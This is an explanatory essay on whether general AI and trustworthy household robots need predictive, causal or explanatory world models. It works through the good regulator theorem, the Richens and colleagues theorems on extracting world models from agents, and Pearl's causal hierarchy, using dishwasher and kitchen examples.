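# Whether general AI and trusted household robots need explanatory models of the world

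## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A world model is information that a system holds and can use to work out how its surroundings behave. A person who sees a cat about to jump onto a table with a glass at its edge uses such information to expect the glass to break. Many AI researchers think a machine with general intelligence would need a world model too. Some also think the machine must model why things happen and be able to explain its own reasoning, and that nobody should trust a robot at home or at work that can do neither.

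The idea of an inner model is older than the field of AI. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed it in his 1943 monograph *The Nature of Explanation*. According to Quanta Magazine, Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, try out alternatives on it and pick the best one before acting. Craik's model was mainly for prediction. Researchers still disagree about whether prediction is enough, or whether an intelligent system also needs causes and explanations.

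### Four theses

The present-day argument combines four claims, and each could be true while others are false:

1. General intelligence requires a predictive model of the world.
2. General intelligence requires a causal or explanatory model of the world.
3. General intelligence requires the ability to explain one's own reasoning.
4. Justified trust in a robot requires that the robot have what thesis 2 or thesis 3 describes.

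Different people defend different theses. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is a prominent advocate of something like thesis 1. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, LeCun suggested in a 2022 position paper that people's ability to learn "internal models of how the world works" may explain why they can act well in situations they have never met. Thórisson (2021) defends thesis 2 and one version of thesis 3 in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, arguing that a machine that learns across many domains without a teacher must generate explanations, know about cause and effect, and be able to inspect its own knowledge. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) contains a more familiar version of thesis 3, that systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI) must give the rationale for their decisions as well as the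 outcomes. The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* (2017) is an early statement of thesis 4. It argues that to trust a cleaning robot or self-driving car, people need it to work well and to explain its decisions, and they need some recourse when it goes wrong.

Establishing thesis 2 also establishes most of thesis 1, because a system that knows what causes what can use that knowledge to predict. Thesis 1 does not imply thesis 2. Thesis 4 is the most separate of the four. A robot that can only load a dishwasher is not generally intelligent, but its owner still has to decide whether to let it handle fragile glasses unsupervised.

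All four theses contain the word "requires", which is much stronger than "benefits from". Electricity is necessary for a dishwasher because the machine cannot run without it. It is not sufficient, since the machine also needs water. Rinse aid is useful but not necessary. A claim of necessity covers every possible case, so a single generally intelligent system without a causal model would refute thesis 2, even if causal models had helped every other system ever built. Finding many systems that have both general intelligence and a causal model would not prove the thesis, because another system might be generally intelligent without one.

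Writers on world models do not always distinguish these terms, but some do. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, note that a fully accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, because a model that is accurate only where the task demands it can support good control. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) applies the same distinction to the view that genuine reasoning requires a world model. It accepts that world models are often critical for systems that act in physical surroundings, but denies that reasoning requires them, since mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles are closed worlds with explicit rules. This is a fair objection about reasoning, but it weakens thesis 1 less, because a system that could only solve puzzles would not be general.

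### Predictive, causal and explanatory models

Suppose that a household robot finds the kitchen floor wet on evenings when the dishwasher has run.

A *predictive model* forecasts what will probably happen next, given the present state and an action. With one, the robot can hear the dishwasher running and predict that there will probably be water on the floor tonight. It can fetch the mop in advance and keep its wheels off the wet patch. If it has mopped before, it can also predict that mopping will leave the floor dry. But the robot's record of past evenings fits more than one explanation. The dishwasher may leak, or the family may run it after large dinners, when somebody also scrubs the pans by hand and splashes water out of the sink. On ordinary evenings, both explanations lead to the same forecast.

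A *causal model* represents which things cause which, and so what would change if someone intervened to alter one of them. Suppose the kitchen floor is wet after large dinners. Leaving the dishwasher off will keep the floor dry if the dishwasher leaks, but not if the water comes from splashing. A robot with a causal model can tell these cases apart and choose the change that works.

Yu and colleagues write the difference as two probabilities. P(future | history) is the probability of a future given what has happened so far. P(future | history, do(actions)) is the probability of a future if an agent takes certain actions, where "do" marks actions that someone sets from outside, regardless of the household's usual habits. A model can get the first right from recorded behaviour and still get the second wrong, because the record may contain few evenings on which anyone did something unusual.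 The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a robot that has tried out its own actions and recorded the results has learned something causal about them, even if its designers only meant to build a predictor. The robot may still not know the effects of changes outside that experience, such as a plumber turning off the water.

An *explanatory model* gives an account of why something happens, in parts that the system or someone else can inspect, criticise and reuse in new situations. In the kitchen, the account might be that the rubber seal on the dishwasher door has worn thin, so water escapes while the machine sprays. The robot can inspect the seal. It can criticise the account by checking where the puddle begins, since a leak from the seal should start under the door, and a puddle that starts under the sink would be evidence against it. It can reuse the idea when water appears in front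 of the washing machine, which also has a rubber seal. The robot can also work out that replacing the seal would let the household keep using the dishwasher, which it could not work out from "the dishwasher causes the puddle" alone. The physicist David Deutsch adds a stricter test, that the details of a good explanation should be hard to vary without spoiling it.

An explanatory model is, to a large extent, only a more detailed causal model, with the seal and the escaping water as extra links in the chain. This is why thesis 2 groups the two together. Still, an experiment may give evidence of a causal model without giving evidence of an explanatory one. For example, it may show that a system has learned that dishwashers wet floors without showing that it has any account of seals.

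Any of these models may be *implicit*, meaning that nobody built it as a separate part but researchers can recover it from the system's behaviour or internal activity. This matters for robots that run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Such a network may have no component that an engineer would call a world model. But Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a policy, the part of a system that selects actions, can be regarded as implicitly containing a model of the world. Someone who offers a robot as a counterexample to thesis 1 therefore has to show more than that its designers did not build one in.

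### What philosophers have meant by explanation

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular conditions. The best-known difficulty for this account is the flagpole example, which *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) uses to separate prediction from explanation. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the length, but only the height explains the length. Later accounts tried to add what derivation leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* covers Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, in which an explanation traces the processes that produced the event, and the unificationist accounts of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, in which it brings many different phenomena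 under a few principles. Another idea, associated with James Woodward, is difference-making. In the rough version given in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, one event explains another if both occurred, the second would not have occurred without the first, and the first has some chance of bringing about the second on other occasions.

No account of explanation is generally accepted, although Posner and colleagues see growing agreement that good explanations identify stable structure that people can reuse. The definitions above draw on several accounts. A causal model contains information about what makes a difference to an outcome. An explanatory model adds the parts of a mechanism, and reusing it on the washing machine is a small example of unification.

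### What "world model" now names

Craik had one kind of object in mind, but Yu and colleagues surveyed recent research and found that "world model" now covers at least six overlapping kinds.

| Kind of object | What it does | How researchers tend to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned environment model | Predicts how the surroundings respond to an action | Reward that an agent earns by planning with it |
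| Latent imagination model | Predicts ahead in a compressed internal code | Quality of the imagined sequences; success in control |
| Future-video predictor | Generates the next stretch of a video | Realism and physical plausibility |
| Interactive neural simulator | Generates a scene that responds to actions step by step | Coherence over long runs; correct ranking of robot controllers |
| Latent predictive representation | Predicts abstract features of the future, without images | Usefulness for planning and for other tasks |
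| Synthetic-data engine or executable planner | Produces example sequences or plans for robots | Improvement in the robots that learn from them |

A system of the third kind could produce a convincing video of a glass falling off a table and still be no help in deciding where to put the glass. Yu and colleagues complain that papers often make claims about decision-making based on tests that only measure how good the video looks.

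Surveys define "world model" differently. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, report that one research community uses the term for little more than a learned function that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, together with a predictor of reward, while others increasingly use it for a general-purpose simulator that can support causal reasoning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, under limited computing resources. A purely predictive model could satisfy that definition, but the paper also requires a true physical world model to explain why something is happening as well as predict what will happen.

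Without an adjective, the term "world model" does not specify which kind of model a system has. So "general intelligence needs a world model" can mean thesis 1 in one paper and thesis 2 in another, and a reader who misses the change will take evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

### Self-explanation and trust

Thesis 3 is also ambiguous. A *self-explanation* is a system's account of its own reasoning, and it may be meant for the system itself or for someone else. Thórisson means the first kind, internal explanations that a learner uses to compare its own hypotheses. He applies the idea even to rabbits, which do not explain their reasoning to others. A person who wants a kitchen robot to explain itself is asking for the second kind, and Thórisson's argument for internal explanations does not show that the robot must be able to provide it.

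*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation that a system can give to others. A trace records the mechanism that produced an output, and a justification gives reasons in terms of the subject matter. If the robot has moved the rug, "water collects there when the dishwasher runs" is a justification, while a record of the activity in its network would be a trace. A language model produces its justifications by the same word-by-word prediction as the rest of its text, so a justification can be sensible even if it played no part in the decision. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the decision.

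Two more terms are useful for thesis 4. A robot's *trustworthiness* is how much it actually deserves to be relied on for a given task. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the robot's trustworthiness. Trust is justified when a person has good grounds for thinking that it is calibrated.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that robots in social settings must accurately explain what caused their actions, what purpose the actions served and which norms the robots took into account. They describe a patrol robot on a public boardwalk near Los Angeles. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police. The buttons did not call the police, and the robot continued its rounds, advising people not to litter. An explanation of the robot's purpose would have helped the bystander, but so would labels on the buttons, or buttons that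 worked. Thesis 4 depends on the stronger claim that no such substitute is ever good enough.

### What counts as general intelligence

The first three theses also depend on what "general intelligence" means. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on this in industry or academia. It sorts definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only what is important. OpenAI's definition concerns performance at most economically valuable work. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, while François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The engineer Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a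 machine can go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, think the notion of general intelligence is flawed because humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues' paper still recommends world models as "a useful mechanism" for planning and for taking on new tasks, which is a much weaker claim than thesis 1.

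*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) defines an AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit. This makes the explanatory half of thesis 2 true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. If a machine ran a household for years and never explained anything, the definition would imply only that it was not an AGI.

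A definition can leave the question open only if it doesn't mention models or explanations. One such definition is that of a *general agent*, a system that can pursue many different goals, including goals with several steps, with a bounded rate of failure. For example, a robot might have to dry the floor, put away the mop and then empty the dishwasher, and fail at such sequences no more than one time in twenty. A proof or an experiment can then address whether the robot could do this without a model of the kitchen.

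## Whether general agents must contain a predictive model

The best-known denial of thesis 1 comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. "Intelligence without representation" (1991) proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a table does not need a stored description of it, which may be out of date by the time the robot uses it. Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could arise from loops between perception and action, with no explicit inner representation of the world. His robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked roughly this way. One layer of control kept a robot from bumping into things, and further layers on top made it wander and explore.

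Kirsh (1991) replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, he accepted that a creature can control "a startling amount of intelligent activity" without reasoning, provided its senses pick out the features that matter for its tasks. Brooks held that the vast majority of intelligent behaviour is like this, but Kirsh thought that a creature without concepts would sooner or later reach a limit.

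Building robots cannot easily settle whether general agents must contain a predictive model. A robot that does its tasks without a model shows only that those tasks do not need one, and a robot that fails without one may be badly built. Thesis 1 is a claim about every possible general agent, so a theorem could do more to settle the question.

### The good regulator theorem

Two decades before Brooks wrote, Conant and Ashby (1970) published a theorem on the subject in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. It concerns regulators, meaning anything that keeps a system in some desired condition. A thermostat is a regulator, and so, in one of their examples, is the brain of a hunter who has to hit a pheasant whatever the wind and the angle of flight. They concluded that a regulator must make a model to succeed, and that a living brain must therefore learn by forming models of its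 environment. The paper had more than 1,700 citations by 2024, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

In their proof, Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, which roughly means making the outcomes vary as little as possible. If a regulator sometimes produces outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2 from the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes from the same state. If several responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the rest without changing the outcome. It then has a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state of the system,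 and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. The word "every" is wrong, because the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and describe the others as unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a heating controller that reliably let a house freeze would produce very uniform outcomes. The most serious problem is that "model" is defined so loosely that a rule giving the same response in every state counts as one. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator the true state of the system, so the regulator doesn't have to infer anything and could qualify as a model by copying its input to its output.

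Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. It must make the best possible decisions. It must receive information in at least two stages, so that it has to remember the early part. It must store no more than it needs to make those decisions. And the later information must determine which of many tasks it faces, with enough variety that any difference in what it should believe about the system would matter to at least one task. For example, a robot might look round the kitchen in the morning and receive a request in the afternoon. Since it cannot know which request will come, it has to remember everything about the kitchen that could matter to any of them. Wentworth proves that what it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible states of the kitchen, given what the robot saw that morning. This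 doesn't yet show that the robot must model how the kitchen changes.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach to keeping the claim true of every good regulator. They show that an observer can interpret any such regulator as having a model. Take a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. If it works, there is a set of acceptable combinations of thermostat state and room state that the two never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the thermostat, an observer can list the room states that go with it in this set and treat the list as what the thermostat "believes" about the room. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the thermostat acts and receives readings, much like the beliefs of a person who draws correct conclusions but sometimes forgets details.

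The theorem is so general that even a doorstop counts as having a model. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its one "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. In their view, the model belongs partly to the observer, and the theorem gives no reason to design regulators by building a model first. Since a doorstop satisfies the theorem, the theorem cannot be evidence for thesis 1 in any interesting sense.

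### The 2025 theorem

A stronger result would have to show that an agent contains true and specific information about how its world behaves. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this form. Planning uses a model of the world and a goal to work out how to act, and inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model. Richens and colleagues instead infer the model from the agent's behaviour and goals.

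Their environment is a *controlled Markov process* with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′ with a fixed probability P. Together, these probabilities form the *transition function*, which fully describes how the environment responds to actions. The agent always sees which state it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out many real kitchens, because a robot that breaks a glass cannot return the kitchen to its earlier state.

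The simplest goal the agent can receive is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action there, either now, at the next step or at some time in the future. A *sequential goal* is an ordered list of these, and its depth, n, is the number of items on the list. A *composite goal* offers a choice between several lists, and the agent need complete only one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This is a choice between two lists of three items each, so its depth is 3.

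The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction δ, called its *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent meets this standard on every composite goal up to depth n and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. They assume nothing about how it was trained or what is inside it.

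Theorem 1 then states that, for any n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. When δ is small and n is large, it shrinks faster than this formula implies, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The estimate is a predictive model in the sense used in the four theses, because someone who has all the transition probabilities can simulate the likely results of any series of actions.

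### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a dishwasher door sticks, and one pull by the robot opens it with probability 0.8. An observer wants to find this number but can only give the robot goals and watch its movements.

The observer sets an either-or goal. The robot must raise one arm, then pull the closed door five times, closing it again after each opening. Only those five pulls count. If the robot raised its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most three times, and if it raised its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than three times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which arm to raise, which amounts to a bet on whether the door will open more than three times.

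The observer then repeats the question with thresholds other than three. The chances follow from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a series of independent attempts.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 99.97% | More than k |
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | More than k |
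| 2 | 5.8% | 94.2% | More than k |
| 3 | 26.3% | 73.7% | More than k |
| 4 | 67.2% | 32.8% | At most k |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | At most k |

A perfect robot changes its bet when the threshold reaches 4, which is the median number of openings. The observer divides 4 by the five pulls and gets 0.8. This matches the door's true probability partly by luck, because five pulls can only give multiples of 0.2, and a door that opens with probability 0.75 would make the robot switch at the same threshold. More pulls give a finer estimate.

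A robot with δ = 0.1 may make the worse bet only when that bet's chance of success is at least 90% of the better bet's. The bets are not that close in any row of the table, so this robot would have to make the same bets as a perfect robot. The tolerance matters more for a door that opens half the time. At a threshold of 2, the two bets are then equally good, so the robot may choose either, and the observer's estimate is 0.4 or 0.6.

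The observer recovers the whole transition function by doing the same for every state, action and outcome. Each pull uses two sub-goals, one for being at the closed door and pulling it and one for the result, and the opening gesture uses one more. Five pulls therefore need a goal depth of 11, and fifty need 101.

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound at n = 11 is √(0.5/9), or about 0.24. This guarantees only that the estimate lies between 0.26 and 0.74, although the actual error in the example was only 0.1. At n = 101, the bound falls to √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it can do so on goals of depth 901, the bound is also about 0.07.

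The theorem requires much less knowledge of rare events. Suppose a glass slips from the robot's gripper one time in a hundred. In fifty attempts the most likely number of slips is zero, so even a perfect robot bets on "at most 0", and the procedure estimates the probability of a slip as 0. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth or some failures may not have to learn unlikely transitions. In a household, these include many of the events an owner would most want a robot to anticipate.

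### Agents that look only one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that no other method could derive one from the agent's policy. Even if an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

The reason is that such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal. It may know that pulling the door is at least as likely to open it as pushing, without knowing whether pulling works nearly always or almost never. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities. This fits Brooks's robots rather well, since a robot that turns away whenever something is close does not need to know what would happen over the next twenty moves.

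### The experiment

The theorem requires the agent to meet its standard on every goal, but real agents tend to be good at some goals and bad at others. Richens and colleagues therefore tested what happens when an agent doesn't meet this requirement. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, then ran a simplified version of the extraction procedure on each one.

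Every group of agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.066 when the procedure used goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. (For comparison, the possible results of an action have an average probability of at least 0.2.) For the agents with the least training, the error stayed near 0.16 at every depth, probably because most of it came from what the agents themselves had learned. The errors also shrank as the depth an agent could handle increased, at about the rate the theorem suggests.

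However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment does show that one can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, even when the agent is far from meeting the theorem's standard. The experiment is no evidence that an agent built without a model would acquire one. That evidence has to come from the theorem itself or from experiments that probe the insides of trained networks.

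### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem, though not completely, to agents that act partly at random and agents that cannot see the true state of the world. The original theorem excluded both cases. It therefore left open whether an agent could avoid learning about its world by acting partly at random, and whether an agent that cannot see the true state would have less to learn.

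For randomised agents, the observer looks at which bet the agent makes more often. The method needs δ to be below one half, because a robot that tosses a fair coin to decide which arm to raise always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. The new bound is also looser. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 again, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.59 for five pulls, which is uninformative because an estimate of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. For fifty pulls it gives about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that does not randomise. Cifuentes compares this to algorithms that make random choices and so can solve a problem with a shallower understanding of it. For any fixed δ below one half, the error still goes to zero as the goals get deeper.

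Cifuentes also proves the stranger result that the same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. The goals require knowledge only for the opening gesture, when the robot must bet correctly on how often the door will open. After that, it can move at random. Because there is no time limit, it will eventually reach the closed door and pull, and it need not notice when this happens.

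This result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states of the world, so that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent that sees nothing could be perfect while knowing nothing. Rewarding speed might also make the result false. Most household goals concern the true state (a person wants the floor to be dry, not just the robot's sensor to read "dry"), but people also care how long the job takes. So the extension covers partial observation only under rather special conditions, and nobody has yet worked out how much an agent must know to achieve, in reasonable time, goals that it can check.

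Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, an either-or goal about fifty pulls is a choice among more than a quadrillion sequences of openings and non-openings. Each of Cifuentes's goals needs only two sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row. For agents that do not randomise, the error then falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. But if the door opens half the time and s is fifty, the informative comparison is between two events that each have a chance of less than one in a quadrillion. Since the failure rate is relative to the best possible agent, the robot has to choose well between two tasks at which it will almost certainly fail, and there is no obvious reason why a useful robot would be good at this.

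### What the theorem leaves open

Recovering a model from an agent's choices does not show that the agent uses one. For a robot in a very small world, engineers could work out the best action for every goal and every history and store the answers in an enormous table. The robot would only look up answers. Theorem 1 would still apply to it, so an observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table, although the robot never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim to have shown only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense.

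Neither the engineers nor a training process could have filled in the table without learning how the world works. The theorem shows that an observer can extract true probabilities about the world from a sufficiently general agent. An observer can also attribute beliefs to a doorstop, or even to a robot that moves at random, but cannot extract such probabilities from either.

A more serious objection is that the goals used in the proof are unlike ordinary chores. When the agent raises its left or right arm, it is in effect answering the question "Will this door open more than three times in five pulls?" It is not very surprising that one can learn about a door from an agent that answers all such questions well. Under the definition that Richens and colleagues use, a general agent should be able to pursue any goal, including this one. They also show that the agent needs to succeed only on a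 small set of composite goals for each transition, and they expect that many other sets would do. But no one has shown that ordinary chores are such a set. A robot might load dishwashers, fold laundry and fetch medicine in thousands of homes, yet give nonsensical answers about how often a sticky door will open. Such a robot could be very useful even though the theorem would not apply to it.

The goals are also unusual because the robot must commit itself with its first movement. A real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can pull the door a few times and see what happens. Brooks suggested that an agent should consult the world instead of a stored description, but an agent given the either-or goals cannot do this. Richens and colleagues recognise that an agent will have to do some learning on the spot if it cannot learn beforehand how its environment works. Their theorem does not cover an agent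 that starts out ignorant and learns quickly, at least until it has learned enough to pass the test without trying things first. Many people would call such an agent general, and it is much closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning than to the theorem's definition.

The model is also only predictive. It gives the effects of each action, but an agent can have all the transition probabilities without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other. A separate 2024 theorem addresses this gap under stronger assumptions.

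### What is left of Brooks's view

Brooks's proposal included advice to engineers not to build an explicit model of the world into a robot, and Theorem 1 does not contradict this advice. Richens and colleagues say that there is no model-free path to general agents, but in machine learning "model-free" usually describes a method of training in which no separate component learns to predict the world. Such a method could still produce a general agent, though the theorem implies that the agent would contain the predictive information implicitly. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build explicit models, since a main attraction of model-free methods was the hope of avoiding the difficulty of learning one. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about engineering. Learning a model may be easier when it is not treated as a separate problem, and Richens and colleagues observe that model-free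 agents have generalised across a wide range of tasks.

Brooks's view also holds for simple, reactive behaviour. Theorem 2 supports it for agents that look only one step ahead, and neither theorem applies to a machine with one job. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it bumps into a chair can clean a floor without being able to predict anything about the chair.

Some intelligent behaviour could not work like this. An agent that can pursue a very wide range of many-step goals, and get them right on the first try, must contain a good deal of accurate information about how its world responds to its actions. Thesis 1 is true of agents that are general in this sense, if "predictive model" means recoverable information. If generality means something looser, such as competence at most of the tasks that people actually set or the ability to learn new ones quickly, thesis 1 is plausible but unproven.

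## Whether generality also requires knowledge of causes

An agent can know how its own actions change the world without knowing much about what causes what. Thesis 2 requires this further knowledge of causes. A standard way to describe it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions about the world into three levels called seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Kind of question | Example in the kitchen |
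|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does one fact indicate about another? | The dishwasher is on tonight. How likely is a wet floor? |
| Doing | What would happen if someone changed something? | If the family keeps the dishwasher off, how likely is a wet floor? |
| Imagining | What would have happened if something had been different? | The dishwasher ran and the floor is wet. Would it have been dry if the machine had stayed off? |

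Complete answers at one level determine the answers at lower levels, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sets out, but in general they do not determine those at higher levels.

### The same records from two kitchens

Suppose that a robot has kept records for 100 evenings.

| | Floor wet | Floor dry |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher on | 40 | 10 |
| Dishwasher off | 10 | 40 |

The floor was wet on 80% of the evenings when the dishwasher ran and on 20% of the others. The owner wants to know whether keeping the machine off would help.

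If a leak in the machine is the only reason for the pattern, keeping it off will leave the floor wet on 20% of evenings instead of the present 50%. But people may run the machine exactly on the evenings they cook, and the floor may be wet because they mop after cooking. In that case, if they keep the machine off and go on cooking, the floor will be wet on 80% of the 50 cooking evenings and 20% of the other 50, which is still 50% of all evenings.

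The right action differs between the two kitchens, but the records are the same, so the robot cannot work out from the records alone which kitchen it is in. Records from a thousand times as many evenings would only make the percentages more precise. Recording when people cook would not help if they always run the dishwasher on those evenings. The family could find out by leaving the dishwasher off on some evenings when they cook. The floor would then be wet about 20% of the time if the dishwasher leaks and about 80% of the time if the water comes from mopping.

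Records can even make the wrong action look better. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic that gives treatment A to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment B to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, the youngest 40% of patients would recover on treatment A, but only the youngest 30% on treatment B. The clinic's records then show a recovery rate of 37.5% for B and zero for A, because everyone who received A was too old to recover. Giving everyone A would still cure more people than giving everyone B.

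### A theorem about changed surroundings

A robot that works in one kitchen with fixed habits may do well with predictions from the first level, but it has difficulty when something changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with enough changes must have learned what causes what.

In this setting, the environment is a network of variables, such as cooking, mopping and the wetness of the floor, linked by cause and effect. The agent sees some of these variables and makes a single decision. Its score, called its utility, depends on the decision and on the state of the environment.

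The changes are called *domain shifts*. Richens and Everitt consider *local interventions*, which alter the value of a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables. Holding the dishwasher off and making every room two degrees warmer are both local interventions. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with a certain probability and another otherwise. The agent learns which shift has occurred but cannot practise under it. Its *regret*, the best possible expected score minus its own expected score, must be at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on all the variables.

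If δ is zero, the agent's decisions under all these shifts determine the whole network of causes that affect the score, including the probabilities. If δ is small but not zero, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

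The proof, like that of the 2025 theorem, depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose the robot must report, before it can see the kitchen, whether the floor will be wet or dry, and scores a point if it is right. An observer tells it that tonight, with probability q, someone will keep the dishwasher switched off, and that otherwise someone will pour a bucket of water on the floor. When q is small, the robot should report "wet".

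In the leaking kitchen, the chance of a wet floor is 0.2q + (1 − q). This falls to one half when q reaches 0.625, so a perfect robot changes its report to "dry" at that point. In the mopping kitchen, the chance is 0.5q + (1 − q), which stays above one half until q reaches 1. From the value of q at which the report changes, the observer can calculate the chance of a wet floor with the dishwasher held off, which is 1 − 1/(2q). This gives 20% for the leaking kitchen and 50% for the mopping kitchen.

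With the dishwasher held on, a similar procedure gives 80% and 50%. Switching the machine on or off therefore makes a difference only in the leaking kitchen. By holding other variables fixed in the same way, the observer can find the causes of the wet floor, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

This result means that no training method could produce a perfect robot from the 100 evenings of records alone, because such a robot makes different reports in the two kitchens. Training would also need experiments, data from changed conditions or prior knowledge about the kitchen. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new conditions contains a hidden problem of causal discovery.

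Richens and Everitt point out that when an agent decides well under every intervention, its decisions are aimed at only a single score, yet reveal how all the variables behind that score affect one another, including variables it cannot observe. One could object that the theorem assumes much of what it proves, since such an agent obviously knows something about interventions, but the result is still substantial. It does depend on a very demanding standard of robustness.

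### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem is hard to apply to real robots mainly because of the range of shifts it requires. A household robot should cope with a new dishwasher or a week of guests, but it may never face most of the possible interventions on most variables in a home. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to have learned some of the causal network, though they do not prove how much.

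The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment. If mopping has no downside, a robot can mop every evening without knowing where the water comes from. The theorem also has exceptions in finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might affect how much the amount of water varies but not its average. If only the average matters, that variable has no effect on the best decision.

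A further assumption is that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its score. This holds for a robot that only predicts whether a floor is wet, but not for one that mops it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and shows how to apply its results to tasks with several steps and hidden states. However, the method in the short version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires that the observer already know which variables directly affect the score and that the agent make perfect decisions.

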